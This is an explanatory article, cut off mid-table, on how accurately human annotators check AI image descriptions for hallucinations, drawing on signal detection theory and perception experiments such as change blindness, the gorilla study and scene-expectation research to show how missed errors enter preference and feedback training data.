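# How reliably people can check AI image descriptions, and what their misses do to feedback data

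## What an annotator has to do to check a description

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and produce text. Their image descriptions sometimes contain hallucinations, which are claims that the image contradicts or does not support. To measure hallucinations and train models to avoid them, developers rely partly on annotators, who look at an image, read a model's description of it, and judge whether the two agree. When an annotator accepts a false claim, the error passes to any model trained on that judgment.

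Take an invented case. A photograph shows a kitchen, and a model describes it in five sentences:

> A woman in a grey apron is slicing bread at a kitchen counter. A brown dog sleeps on the floor behind her. A red cup stands to the left of the bread. Three lemons lie in a bowl by the window. The label on a jar next to the bowl reads "Honey".

The description gives the wrong color for the cup, which is blue in the photograph. The rest of the description is accurate, but it omits the pot boiling over on the stove.

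These proportions are realistic. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had annotators check model descriptions sentence by sentence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, wrote an average of 5.0 sentences per image, and 92.4% of its sentences were correct, or about one false sentence in every two or three descriptions. Across the models, errors were most often in the second to fourth sentences, after a safe, general opening.

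The five sentences contain roughly twenty claims, or single checkable statements, such as that there is a dog, that it is brown, and that it is asleep. For each claim, the annotator has to read it, remember it, find the relevant part of the image, compare the two, and decide whether the claim is correct.

Clark and Chase timed people on a simpler version of this task, showing them a star and a plus sign, one above the other, with a sentence such as "star isn't above plus". Their 1972 abstract, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, describes four stages in strict order: encoding the sentence, encoding the picture, comparing the two, and responding. In this model, according to Cheng and Huang's *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures* (1980), the verdict starts at "true" and changes only when the comparison finds a mismatch. If people check image descriptions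 in anything like this way, an annotator who stops checking early will accept the description. They could accept that a cup is red, for example, just because they hadn't yet noticed that it is blue.

In the kitchen example, an annotator can go wrong while reading the description. "A red cup stands to the left of the bread" makes three claims, and an annotator who takes in only the gist will look for a cup beside the bread, find one, and move on without checking its colour. The annotator also has to hold the claim in mind. Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980) describe some people who turn the sentence into a mental image and compare the picture with that, and others who remember the words and describe the picture to themselves in words too. Presumably either kind of person can forget "red" before checking the photograph, and real sentences give them more to forget, since Gemini 3 Pro's averaged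 17.4 words.

Clark and Chase's model has no search stage because a star and a plus sign don't need to be searched for. In a photograph, the annotator must first find the object described, and this search can lead them to accept a false claim or reject a true one. If a shelf behind the woman holds another cup that really is red, the annotator may check that cup and accept the false claim. If they don't find a cup quickly, they may mark a true claim as false. Something similar seems to have happened with text in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where crowd workers compared short highlights with longer source descriptions. Experts reviewed 20 annotations for each type of error and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked whatever they could not quickly locate.

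In simple displays, comparing is mostly the safest step. Cheng and Huang gave 30 students sentences like "The figure on the right is a triangle" beside a dotted figure. False sentences took 199 milliseconds longer to judge than true ones when the figure was clear, but only 153 milliseconds longer when random dots obscured it. If the extra time came only from comparing, the visual noise should not have changed the gap. The researchers concluded that reading the sentence first makes a matching picture easier to take in and a mismatched one harder, so the words have an effect while the person is still taking in the picture. Even so, the students' mistakes came mostly from the word "isn't" and seldom from failing to notice a mismatch. People compare well when there is one claim and one figure, but this may not carry over to twenty claims about a crowded kitchen.

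Finally, the annotator has to decide whether the description is correct, and studies differ in their rules for doubtful cases. Saito and colleagues offered three labels, correct, incorrect and unknown, and reserved "unknown" for things too small to make out or not visible at all, such as a smell. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told annotators to treat a factual claim that the image cannot confirm as a hallucination, such as "This is a beach in Thailand" written about a generic tropical beach. Under Saito and colleagues' rule, annotators would presumably label that sentence unknown, and it would be left out of the dataset instead of counted as an error.

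### How the verdict reaches the model

An annotator can rank, label or correct descriptions. To rank, the annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, which yields a preference pair. This is quick, but the choice is often hard. One response may get a cup wrong and some lemons right, while the other does the reverse. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators usually cannot agree on an overall ranking when each response has its own merits and flaws.

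Labelling requires more detailed judgments. In *ZINA* (2025), annotators click on each wrong word and choose one of six error types. In *GAVEL* (2026), they explain the error and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it. The box is good evidence that the annotator found the right place, but annotators draw one only for sentences they reject, so there is no record of where they looked before accepting a sentence. Developers can use these error labels to train automatic detectors, which then filter false descriptions out of training data.

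Yu and colleagues had annotators correct responses by rewriting the false segments. The annotators rewrote an average of 2.65 segments in a text of about 64 words. The original then serves as the worse response and the corrected text as the better one, so the two differ only where the annotator changed something. If the annotator overlooks an error, such as a false mention of a red cup, it remains in both versions.

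Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which learns to give preferred responses higher scores. They then have the vision-language model write new responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the vision-language model towards higher scores without letting it drift far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the vision-language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Neither procedure includes a step where someone checks the annotator's judgment against the photograph.

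### False claims and omissions

The kitchen description could have contained other kinds of errors. The table lists the common kinds of hallucination and the share of each among the segments that annotators corrected for Yu and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a dog where the floor is empty, or where a cat lies | 41.2% |
| Position | the cup on the wrong side of the bread | 20.3% |
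| Number | three lemons where there are four | 16.5% |
| Attribute | a red cup that is blue | 10.0% |
| Action | slicing bread that the woman is in fact buttering | 5.3% |
| Misread text | "Honey" on a jar that reads "Home-made" | no separate figure |

Another 6.8% of the corrections were miscellaneous. Researchers define error types differently, so shares from different datasets are hard to compare. For instance, Saito and colleagues count a wrong action as an attribute error, and *HalluScope* (2026) uses twelve types, with a wrong count separate from a wrong comparison between quantities.

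The mix of errors has probably shifted since 2023. Attribute errors are the most common type for many models in Saito and colleagues' data, and *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) describes misidentified objects as now uncommon. Annotators now more often have to catch errors like the wrong colour for a cup that is in the image. Saito and colleagues considered false sentences harder to detect reliably than true ones, so as a safeguard they reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked incorrect. This works well for catching true sentences wrongly marked as false. But a false sentence that every annotator accepted would not have triggered a review, and only the researchers' spot checks could have caught it.

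The boiling pot is an omission, something important in the image that the description leaves out. When a description makes a false claim, the annotator knows from the text what to check. Someone who reads "red cup" knows to look for a cup and check its colour. But nothing in the description directs the annotator to the stove, so to notice the pot they have to look over the whole photograph, decide what the description should have mentioned, and then check the text for gaps.

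Ananthram and colleagues made omissions checkable by giving annotators an expert's description to compare with the model's. They used art from the US National Gallery of Art, for which experts had already written exhaustive descriptions, and recruited 24 art history students. Half of the students marked mistakes in the model's text and then marked the passages of the expert's text that the model had failed to cover. Each of these judgments took 18 minutes on average. The other half ranked pairs of descriptions, which took about 5 minutes a pair. They agreed less about omissions (0.409, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about mistakes (0.509). The best of the four models, GPT-4o, covered only 50.1% of what the experts had described. Most annotation projects have no expert description to compare against, and some leave omissions out on purpose. Mickus and colleagues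 asked whether the output was true of the image but not whether it was complete.

### Counting hits and misses

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments made under uncertainty, provides terms for scoring annotators. The "signal" is an error in the description. A hit is a false claim that the annotator marks as false, and a miss is a false claim that the annotator accepts. A false alarm is a true claim that the annotator marks as false. Suppose an annotator checks 1,000 sentences, each counted as one claim, with Gemini 3 Pro's error rate. That rate determines how many sentences are false and how many are true, but the annotator's performance is made up.

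| | Marked false | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 50 hits | 26 misses | 76 |
| True sentences | 46 false alarms | 878 correct acceptances | 924 |

This annotator is right about 928 sentences out of 1,000, and someone who accepted every sentence without looking at the images would be right about 924. When errors are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring how many of them annotators miss. The useful figure is the hit rate, or catch rate (h), which is the share of false claims that annotators notice. Here it is 50 out of 76, or 66%. The false alarm rate is 46 out of 924, or 5%.

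Two further quantities separate how well people can tell false from true from how ready they are to object. Imagine that every claim strikes the annotator as more or less suspicious, that false claims strike them as more suspicious on average, and that both groups spread out in bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the annotator starts to object, measured from the midpoint between the averages. With z standing for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

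d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The annotator in the table has a discrimination score (d′) of about 2.05 and a criterion (c) of about 0.62. A positive criterion means a lean towards accepting. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion of zero, the annotator would catch about 64 of the 76 false sentences instead of 50, but would also wrongly mark about 141 true ones instead of 46. A low catch rate can therefore come from poor discrimination or from reluctance to object, and the remedies differ. Telling annotators to be stricter moves the criterion but does not improve d′.

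### Why a careful person can still miss

In signal detection theory, a miss counts the same whether the annotator never looked at the cup or looked at it and misjudged it. Perception researchers make finer distinctions. Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two views when the change draws no attention, as when someone compares a photograph with an edited copy and does not see that the cup has changed colour. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else, as when an annotator counting lemons does not see the pot boiling over. Confident misperception is a confident but wrong report of what is in view or of what one noticed. For example, an annotator might sincerely but wrongly say that the cup is red, or that they had checked its colour.

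All three can happen to people who are trying, unlike carelessness, where the annotator skims or clicks through to finish sooner. Project managers can limit carelessness with pay, monitoring and attention checks, and *Real-World Summarization* excluded everyone who failed such a check. Lack of expertise is a separate problem. A person may study a painted bird for ten minutes and still not know whether "falcon" is the right word, which is one reason to recruit art historians to judge descriptions of art.

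When an image is ambiguous, annotators can disagree without either of them missing an error. For example, two careful people can disagree about whether a cup under a warm lamp is red or orange. Some of the disagreement in annotation data must come from this kind of ambiguity. Mickus and colleagues measured how far their annotators agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination. Agreement was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs and 0.57 for responses into which people had deliberately written an error. They think that what counts as a hallucination is often subjective. Low agreement therefore can't be used to count misses, especially since two annotators who overlook the same error agree with each other.

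A simple way to find out why an annotator missed an error is to point to the relevant part of the image. An annotator who overlooked a blue cup will immediately agree that it is blue, but one who finds its colour ambiguous will keep disagreeing, and one who doesn't know enough to name a bird still won't be able to name it. A careless annotator would also agree about the cup, so distinguishing carelessness from a genuine oversight requires some evidence of effort, such as time spent on the image or passed attention checks.

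## Experiments on failing to notice what is in view

Perception researchers also point things out, often with a word, to work out why people miss them. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered copy until the observer found the difference. The alterations were large, yet people often needed ten seconds or more to find one, and about 50 seconds with some photographs. When they first saw a word on the screen naming what would change, they found the change much sooner.

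### Changes hidden by a flicker

The photograph appeared twice, then the altered copy twice, each time for 240 milliseconds followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. This cycle repeated until the observer pressed a key or 60 seconds had passed. Observers who pressed the key had to say what had changed and where, so guessing didn't help.

The experiments used 48 colour photographs of real scenes. In each, one object appeared and disappeared, moved, or switched colour, for instance between blue and red. Each experiment had ten participants, who knew which kinds of change to expect and had practised on six examples.

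To test whether it mattered what changed, the researchers asked five other people to describe each photograph briefly. They called a thing central if at least three of the five mentioned it and marginal if nobody did. Observers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a central change and 10.9 seconds to find a marginal one, although the marginal changes covered a somewhat larger area. For example, they took 10.4 seconds to see a railing move behind some people and 2.6 seconds to see a helicopter move about as far.

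Without the blanks, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average, and marginal changes were no harder to find than central ones. Normally a change produces a flash of movement that draws attention to its location. The blanks make the whole picture flash, so the observer has to search it piece by piece. Showing each version for an unbroken 560 milliseconds instead of 240 hardly helped, which suggests that the difficulty was not mainly a lack of time to take in the photograph.

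In the third experiment, a word or two appeared on the screen for three seconds before the flicker began. In one condition, the words always named the part of the scene that would change. In the other, they did so half the time and otherwise named a different part. People found both central and marginal changes much faster after correct words, and when the words were always correct, the difference between the two kinds of change was no longer statistically significant. Incorrect words slowed people down slightly, but that could have been chance. The flicker was the same as before, so the changes had been visible all along, and observers had been slow to find them because they didn't know where to look.

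A claim about a red cup cues an annotator in much the same way, and the experiment suggests that they will find the cup quickly, even if nobody would normally mention it.

Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only while attending to what changes. This can be hard to believe because people overestimate how much they notice. In *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, Rensink (2018) recalls that some of the paper's reviewers thought the effect was impossible, while others thought it was obvious.

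### Looking straight at a change and missing it

People may miss a change because they are looking somewhere else. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000), in *Picture Changes During Blinks*, tested this by recording the eye movements of ten students. The researchers used the same 48 photographs but switched between the original and the altered version whenever the student blinked, which hides the switch much as a grey blank does. If the student had found nothing after 15 blinks or 48 seconds, the computer made the change in full view.

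Students most often spotted central changes at the first blink. With marginal changes, they most often found nothing until the computer stopped waiting for a blink. This was partly because their eyes landed on the marginal things less often. In a typical trial, their gaze kept returning to the same places and never reached large areas of the picture. But even when a student's gaze was within one degree of the change, or about 1.4 centimetres on the screen at their viewing distance, they missed it more than 40% of the time. When their gaze was 2 to 10 degrees away, they missed it about 90% of the time.

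These figures are rough. The researchers discarded 64 of the 480 trials because of faulty blink detection or eye movements during the blink, and they advise caution about the rest. They also pooled all three kinds of change. When an object moved, they treated the midpoint between its two positions as the location of the change, so a student counted as looking at the change may have been looking at the gap between them. Each blink counts separately in the percentages, so a student who missed a change twice and then saw it contributed two misses and one success.

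O'Regan and colleagues think that people attend to some aspects of what they are looking at and not to others. They cite film experiments in which Levin and Simons replaced the actor at the centre of attention during a cut, without viewers noticing. In the kitchen photograph, an annotator might look straight at the cup to check that it is left of the bread and never register its colour. Eye-movement recordings would therefore be weak evidence that an annotator had checked every claim about the things they looked at.

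### An unexpected gorilla

In the flicker and blink experiments, people had to compare two versions of a picture. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, studied whether people notice something that requires no comparison. They showed 192 observers, almost all of them students, a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and the other in black. Each observer counted one team's passes, keeping a single count in the easy task and separate counts of bounced and aerial passes in the hard task. After about 45 seconds, either a tall woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a black gorilla suit walked through the game and was in view for five seconds.

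Some observers saw an ordinary video, and others saw a transparent one, made by laying separate recordings over each other so that people seemed to walk through one another. Each observer took part in one of the sixteen conditions. The table gives the percentage who noticed the visitor.

| Video and visitor | Easy count, white team | Easy count, black team | Hard count, white team | Hard count, black team |
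|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, umbrella woman | 58% | 92% | 33% | 42% |
| Transparent, gorilla | 8% | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Ordinary, umbrella woman | 100% | 58% | 83% | 58% |
| Ordinary, gorilla | 42% | 83% | 50% | 58% |

Overall, 46% of observers missed the visitor, and 33% missed it in the ordinary videos. Each condition had only twelve people, so one person changes its figure by about 8 percentage points, and the pooled comparisons are more reliable than the figure for any single condition. In a further version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest. It was on screen for nine seconds, and 6 of 12 new observers noticed it.

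Carelessness doesn't explain these misses. Simons and Chabris excluded anyone who admitted losing count, and among the rest, noticing the unexpected figure was barely related to how accurately they counted. Radiologists have missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, so expertise doesn't prevent such misses either.

### How the task affects noticing

Among people following the black team, 58% noticed the gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The choice of team made little difference to whether people noticed the umbrella woman, who wore pale colours that matched neither team.

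*How not to be Seen* (2001) examined this kind of similarity with simple moving shapes. People were more likely to notice an unexpected object the more it resembled the items they were following. According to the summary in *Jurassic Mark* (2021), people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were far more likely to notice an extra black shape than an extra white one, the reverse was true for people who tracked white shapes, and the rate of noticing a grey shape was in between.

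The effect also occurs with still images, which are closer to what annotators check than a basketball game is. In the experiments that *Jurassic Mark* reports, viewers looked for patterns among the blue points of a scatterplot, and 93% of them failed to notice that the green points formed a dinosaur. An annotator checking the cup, the bread and the lemons has in effect been told to ignore the rest of the kitchen, including the pot on the stove.

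*The gorilla in the machine* (Belledonne and Yildirim, 2026) presents a computer model of how people might fail to notice what is in view. The model keeps a detailed record of each object that matters to the task and merges everything else into coarse summaries, which take less computation to maintain. If an unexpected object looks like the things in a summary, the model groups it with them and doesn't record it separately. This is how someone following the white team might miss a black gorilla among players in black shirts. The model reproduced earlier results on noticing and predicted a new one, which the researchers confirmed in a preregistered experiment.

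Task difficulty also matters, but not in every case. In the gorilla study, 64% of people given the easy counting task noticed the visitor, compared with 45% of those given the hard one. Most of that difference came from the transparent videos. In the ordinary videos, the figures were 71% and 62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou (2014), in *Blinded by the load*, argue that whether people notice something in view depends on perceptual load, meaning how much the main task requires them to take in. In their theory, people can't choose to leave perceptual capacity unused, so whatever the main task doesn't use goes to other things in view. A heavy task leaves none to spare. They describe an experiment in which people tracked moving letters while an unexpected cross moved across the screen. 71% noticed the cross when the letters moved slowly, and 32% did when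 the letters moved fast.

Unlike these observers, annotators expect to find errors. But load also affects how well people detect things they expect. Lavie and colleagues describe experiments in which Macdonald and Lavie told people to watch for a small squiggle at the edge of the display while they searched for a letter. In some of the experiments, people answered the letter task only after saying whether they had seen the squiggle, so they had little time to forget it. Their sensitivity (d′) to the squiggle was still lower when the letter search was harder.

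According to the same theory, loading a person's memory can make them notice more, because they lose some control over what they attend to and are more easily distracted. An annotator who holds a 17-word sentence in mind while searching a crowded photograph has both kinds of load, and the theory gives no simple prediction about which effect would be stronger.

### Whether people really see nothing

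Simons and Chabris asked their observers up to four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, walk across the screen. Only one person who didn't mention the gorilla or the woman at the first question reported seeing her or it at a later one. Still, people who saw something may say no because they are unsure of what they saw, or worry that a yes would suggest they had neglected the counting.

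Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this possibility in five experiments with more than 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). In the first, 374 people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. 68 of the 107 (63.6%) chose correctly, while guessing would give about half. In a later experiment, even people who said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

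Nartker and colleagues also measured false alarms by showing some people no extra object. In the largest experiment, 71% of people reported something when an object had appeared, and 7% did when nothing had. These rates give a criterion (c) of 0.45, a bias towards saying no. The researchers conclude that inattention may weaken awareness without removing it.

The paper's reviewers were less impressed, and eLife published their comments with it. One reasoned that if 39 people chose the wrong side, about 39 others must have chosen the right one by luck, which leaves 29 who had some information about the line. Counting those 29 as having noticed it lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. In the other experiments, the same correction lowered the rate by about 1 to 8 percentage points, so a sizeable share of people still seemed to have missed the object. Nartker and colleagues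 reject this calculation because it sorts people into those who saw and those who didn't, while they think awareness comes in degrees. Another reviewer objected that many studies, including the gorilla study, had already asked follow-up questions. But the gorilla study's follow-up questions were also yes-or-no questions, and people can lean towards no on all of them, which weakens the objection.

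Whichever side is right, the annotation data is the same, because an annotator who faintly registers the boiling pot but reports nothing leaves the omission unrecorded, just like one who never saw it. The difference would matter for fixing the problem, since people who are only reluctant to report what they saw might answer a more specific question correctly. The gain may be small, though. In the largest experiment, when the object moved across the screen for five seconds, people who denied noticing it were barely better than chance at naming its colour (d′ of 0.12) or shape (0.23), and they could not say which side it had been on.

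Another explanation is that people may see the gorilla and immediately forget it. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment by Becklen and Cervone that makes this less likely. Becklen and Cervone stopped a similar video while a woman with an umbrella was halfway across the screen, so she was in the last image people saw. Only 7% reported her, compared with 35% of people who watched to the end. But Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, treats it as an open question whether people fail to experience the item or fail to remember it.

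The original explanation of the flicker experiments was that people can attend to only a few things at a time, but George and Flombaum (2026), in *Attention in crisis*, argue that the results don't require any such limit. The visual system pools features over regions that grow larger towards the edge of view, so fine detail is lost away from where a person is looking. George and Flombaum built a model of this pooling and compared it with how long people took to find changes in flickering photographs. The size of the real change in the model's output did not predict search times, but a measure that also included "change noise" did. Change noise is the apparent change that pooling creates in parts of the picture that stay the same. On this account, a change is hard to find when it is away from the point of gaze and much of the rest of the picture also seems to be changing.

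They also found that photographs people searched slowly when upright tended to be searched slowly upside down, and took this as evidence that the structure of the image matters more than attention. This is less persuasive than the result from the model, because people can usually still tell what is interesting in an upside-down photograph. Both accounts can explain why a word naming the object helps. In the older one, the word directs people's limited attention to the object, and in George and Flombaum's, it leads them to select one area, which reduces the noise from everywhere else.

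### How much of this applies to checking descriptions

None of these experiments measured how often annotators miss false claims or asked people to judge hundreds of sentences, most of them true, so their figures can't substitute for that miss rate. The flicker experiments mainly measured how long observers took to find a change. Observers knew that something was changing and had up to a minute per trial, and they identified the wrong change or failed to identify one in only about 1% of trials. The gorilla study measured whether each person noticed one surprise, and the share who noticed it ranged from 8% to 100% depending on the condition.

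The reason people miss things might carry over to annotation, depending on how alike the tasks are. One large difference is that the annotator's photograph stays in view. *When Good Observers Go Bad* (Rensink, 2000) breaks change detection into steps. The observer loads part of the first picture into short-term visual memory, holds it through the blank, compares it with the second picture and, if nothing has changed, moves on to another part. Change blindness can come from a failure at any of these steps. An annotator can avoid some of these failures by looking back and forth between the cup and the words "red cup". In his 2018 article, Rensink accepted other researchers' point that change blindness doesn't reveal much about people's ability to represent a scene that stays still. If George and Flombaum are right, the difference is even larger, because a still photograph doesn't alternate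 with anything and so produces no change noise. The annotator would only need to look near enough to the cup to see it clearly.

Another difference is that nothing in the photograph changes. The flicker experiments suggest that this doesn't make errors easier to find. Without the blanks, people found changes in under a second because movement drew their attention to the right place. When a description gets the color of the blue cup wrong, no movement in the photograph draws the annotator's attention to the mismatch. The annotator has to go through the picture one thing at a time, like an observer who sees the blanks.

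The description gives annotators a list of things to check, and each claim about an object works somewhat like the word in the third flicker experiment. This is the best reason to expect annotators to do well on named objects. However, the correct words in that experiment always named something that was in the photograph and would change. A false claim can name a dog that isn't in the image, and the annotator then has to decide when they have searched enough. Even when the object is there, the blink experiment suggests that people can look directly at it and miss its colour or position.

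Most claims in a description also direct attention away from any particular error. If only the cup is described wrongly, the sentences about the dog, the lemons and the honey jar are like the incorrect words in the flicker experiment. Those words slowed observers only a little, presumably because the observers knew there was a change and kept looking until they found it. An annotator doesn't know whether a description contains an error, and may stop once the parts they have checked look right.

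These experiments are more relevant to omissions, which come with no cue at all, though how relevant depends on the instructions. According to Rensink's 2000 article, inattentional blindness vanishes once people suspect that they will be tested on the extra item, whereas change blindness remains strong even when people are looking for the change. An annotator whose only job is to mark false sentences is therefore in much the same position as someone counting passes, and may not notice the boiling pot. The gorilla study applies less directly if the instructions also ask for omissions. However, *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can miss even a conspicuous thing they are searching for when it appears in an unexpected setting.

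The flicker results also suggest which omissions are hardest to notice. Most people describing the kitchen would probably mention a pot boiling over, so it would be central. The number of hooks on the wall would be marginal, and an annotator who isn't looking for it might never notice that the description omits it.

Ranking two long responses is probably the annotation task most like a flicker experiment. The annotator reads one response, remembers part of it and then reads the other. Both may mention a cup beside the bread, and the annotator may not notice that one calls it red and the other blue. The responses direct attention to objects in the photograph without marking where the two descriptions disagree. Rensink reports that people can see only about four items change at a time in simple displays, though memory for sentences may work differently. He also describes earlier work by McConkie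 and Zola, in which readers mostly failed to notice when text switched between upper and lower case during an eye movement. Readers have little reason to care about letter case, so they might do better with a changed colour word. Both responses also stay on the screen, so the annotator can compare them sentence by sentence if they have time and some reason to suspect a difference.

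## Experiments on seeing what one expects and being sure of it

Annotators also bring expectations to a photograph. Suppose the kitchen description also mentioned a toaster on the counter. The annotator, who has seen many kitchens with toasters, would have to decide whether the photograph contains one.

### Expected objects

Psychologists have studied this kind of decision by giving people the name of an object and a very brief view of a scene, then asking whether the object was there. In several of these studies, people did better with objects that suited the scene. The scene may help people see the expected object, or people may just say yes to it more often, whether or not it is there.

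Hollingworth and Henderson tried to separate the two in *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?* (1998). This is harder than it sounds. Take an invented person who is asked about a toaster in two rooms:

| Room | Says yes when the toaster is there | Says yes when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 90% | 30% |
| Bathroom | 70% | 10% |

With the toaster's presence as the signal, d′ is 1.81 in both rooms. This person can tell a present toaster from an absent one equally well in either room but is more inclined to say yes in the kitchen. An experimenter who averaged the last column and used 20% for both rooms would get a d′ of 2.12 for the kitchen and 1.37 for the bathroom, and would wrongly conclude that toasters are easier to see in kitchens.

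Hollingworth and Henderson argued that earlier work had gone wrong in much this way. When they measured mistaken "yes" answers separately for expected and unexpected objects, the advantage for expected objects disappeared. It was also absent when people chose between two objects that suited the scene equally well or equally badly, so that expectation couldn't favour either answer. Other researchers have since found that a suitable background does help people recognise objects, so the question is still open.

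If a kitchen setting makes toasters easier to see, annotators should be good at noticing when a description mentions a toaster that isn't there. If the setting only makes them more likely to say yes, they will accept an invented toaster more often than an invented bathtub. Annotators can look at an image for much longer than people in these experiments could, and using that time should weaken either effect.

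People can also remember expected objects that weren't there. Brewer and Treyens (1981) had participants wait in an office and later asked them what it had contained. Some recalled books, although the office had none. An annotator still has the photograph on the screen, but may not check it again if they already feel sure. Someone who has looked over the kitchen and then reads about a toaster might think they remember seeing one.

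A vision-language model makes a similar-looking error when it describes a toaster in a kitchen that doesn't have one. The model learned from images and captions in which toasters mostly appear in kitchens, and people learned what to expect from much the same kinds of rooms. This suggests that models tend to invent the objects that annotators are most ready to accept. That is an inference, since neither study used model descriptions. People who misremember an office may be doing something quite different from a model that has the image as input, but the inference only requires their expectations to overlap. If they do, annotators should catch fewer planted errors when the false object suits the scene than when it doesn't.

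### Objects of the wrong size

Expectations can also make people overlook things. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) showed 60 observers 42 computer-generated scenes. Before each scene, the observer read the name of an object, such as a toothbrush. They then had one second to search for it and reported whether it was there. Half of the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those the researchers had enlarged only the object, to three to four times its normal size.

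People missed the giant objects more often, although one would expect a bigger toothbrush to be easier to find. To check that the objects were recognisable, the researchers had another 105 people name them against a plain grey background. When an object was one of the 30 that more than 80% of these people named correctly, observers in the main experiment missed it 16% of the time at normal size and 29% of the time at giant size. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, so that the toothbrush was just as big on the screen but in proportion to the sink, people found it almost every time.

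Hollingworth and Henderson's objection doesn't apply here because the normal and giant objects appeared in the same scenes, and the researchers used those scenes without the object to measure mistaken yeses for both. Across all objects, d′ was 2.09 for normal objects and 1.68 for giant ones.

Observers looked about as close to the giant objects they missed as to the normal-sized ones they missed. When their gaze landed within two degrees of the object, they still missed 24% of the giant objects and 12% of the normal-sized ones. As in the blink experiment, looking at something didn't guarantee noticing it. Some observers may have seen the giant toothbrush but decided it couldn't be a real one, and yes-or-no answers can't rule this out.

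An annotator who made this mistake would mark a true claim as false. The risk is greatest with unusual photographs, such as a shop display with an oversized toothbrush. But annotators have more than a second to look at an image. The observers' disadvantage with giant objects also shrank in the last of five blocks of trials, so people who often check strange images may get used to them.

Eckstein and colleagues also tested three neural networks that detect objects. The networks were no less likely to detect giant objects than normal-sized ones, but they made errors that people rarely make. For example, one gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, even though the keyboard was five times as big as the hand. The researchers think people miss giant objects because they quickly dismiss anything of the wrong size, which usually prevents such mistakes.

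These were object detectors from 2017, and current vision-language models may handle size much better. Still, the keyboard is a counterexample to the inference about toasters. A model can also make errors that clash with what people expect, and annotators should catch those easily.

### Comparing a sentence with a picture

After finding the right object, the annotator still has to compare it with the words. In Clark and Chase's experiments with pictures of a star and a plus sign, people took longer to judge false sentences, and the word "isn't" slowed them down several times as much.

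Their model explains why. Suppose the description reads "The cup isn't red" and the cup is blue. The verdict starts at "true". The person first compares "the cup is red" with the blue cup, finds a mismatch, and changes the verdict to "false". They then account for "isn't" and change it back to "true". Someone who forgets one of these two changes will give the wrong answer. If the cup were red, the verdict would change only once, from "true" to "false".

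Carpenter and Just (1975), in *Sentence Comprehension*, explained the same delays as the result of a single repeated operation. In their model, a person breaks the sentence and the picture into corresponding parts and compares one pair at a time. At a mismatch, they change the verdict, mark that pair as dealt with, and start again from the first pair. A sentence takes longer if it requires more comparisons. "Isn't" adds time because people reach it late and then have to go back over the earlier pairs.

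Both models assume that the person checks every relevant part of the sentence. This is reasonable for a sentence about a star and a plus sign, and it fits the finding that Cheng and Huang's students seldom overlooked a mismatch. But an annotator reading a five-sentence description may never check the word "red" against the image.

Few sentences in image descriptions contain "isn't", but some contain other negatives, such as "There are no people in the background." An annotator has to search the whole background to check that sentence. The instructions can add another negative by asking annotators to tick every sentence that is not accurate. An annotator who sees a man in the background then has to work out that the sentence is wrong and therefore needs a tick. The laboratory results suggest that annotators would make more mistakes in such cases, and that asking whether each sentence is true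 or false would be safer.

### Overestimating one's own noticing

An annotator who has skipped a comparison may not know it. Psychologists use the term "change blindness blindness" for people's tendency to overestimate how well they would detect changes. The best-known figures come from a 2000 study by Levin and colleagues. People's predictions of success averaged 83% for changes that only 11% of people had noticed in earlier experiments, according to *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007).

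Beck and colleagues then asked whether people overestimate themselves when they are deliberately looking for changes. They made pairs of photographs of furnished rooms, a dinner table and similar scenes, with 4 to 11 objects in each. The second photograph in each pair had one object replaced with a different one, such as a clock with a picture. A blank screen appeared for a fifth of a second between the two photographs.

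One group of 23 students knew that something would change and saw the first photograph for two seconds. Another 102 students searched a photograph for a pair of eyeglasses. There were no eyeglasses in it, so they had to look through the whole picture. After they answered, the changed photograph appeared, and the experimenter asked what was different. The table shows how many students identified the new object.

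| Objects in the photograph | Looking for a change | Looking for eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

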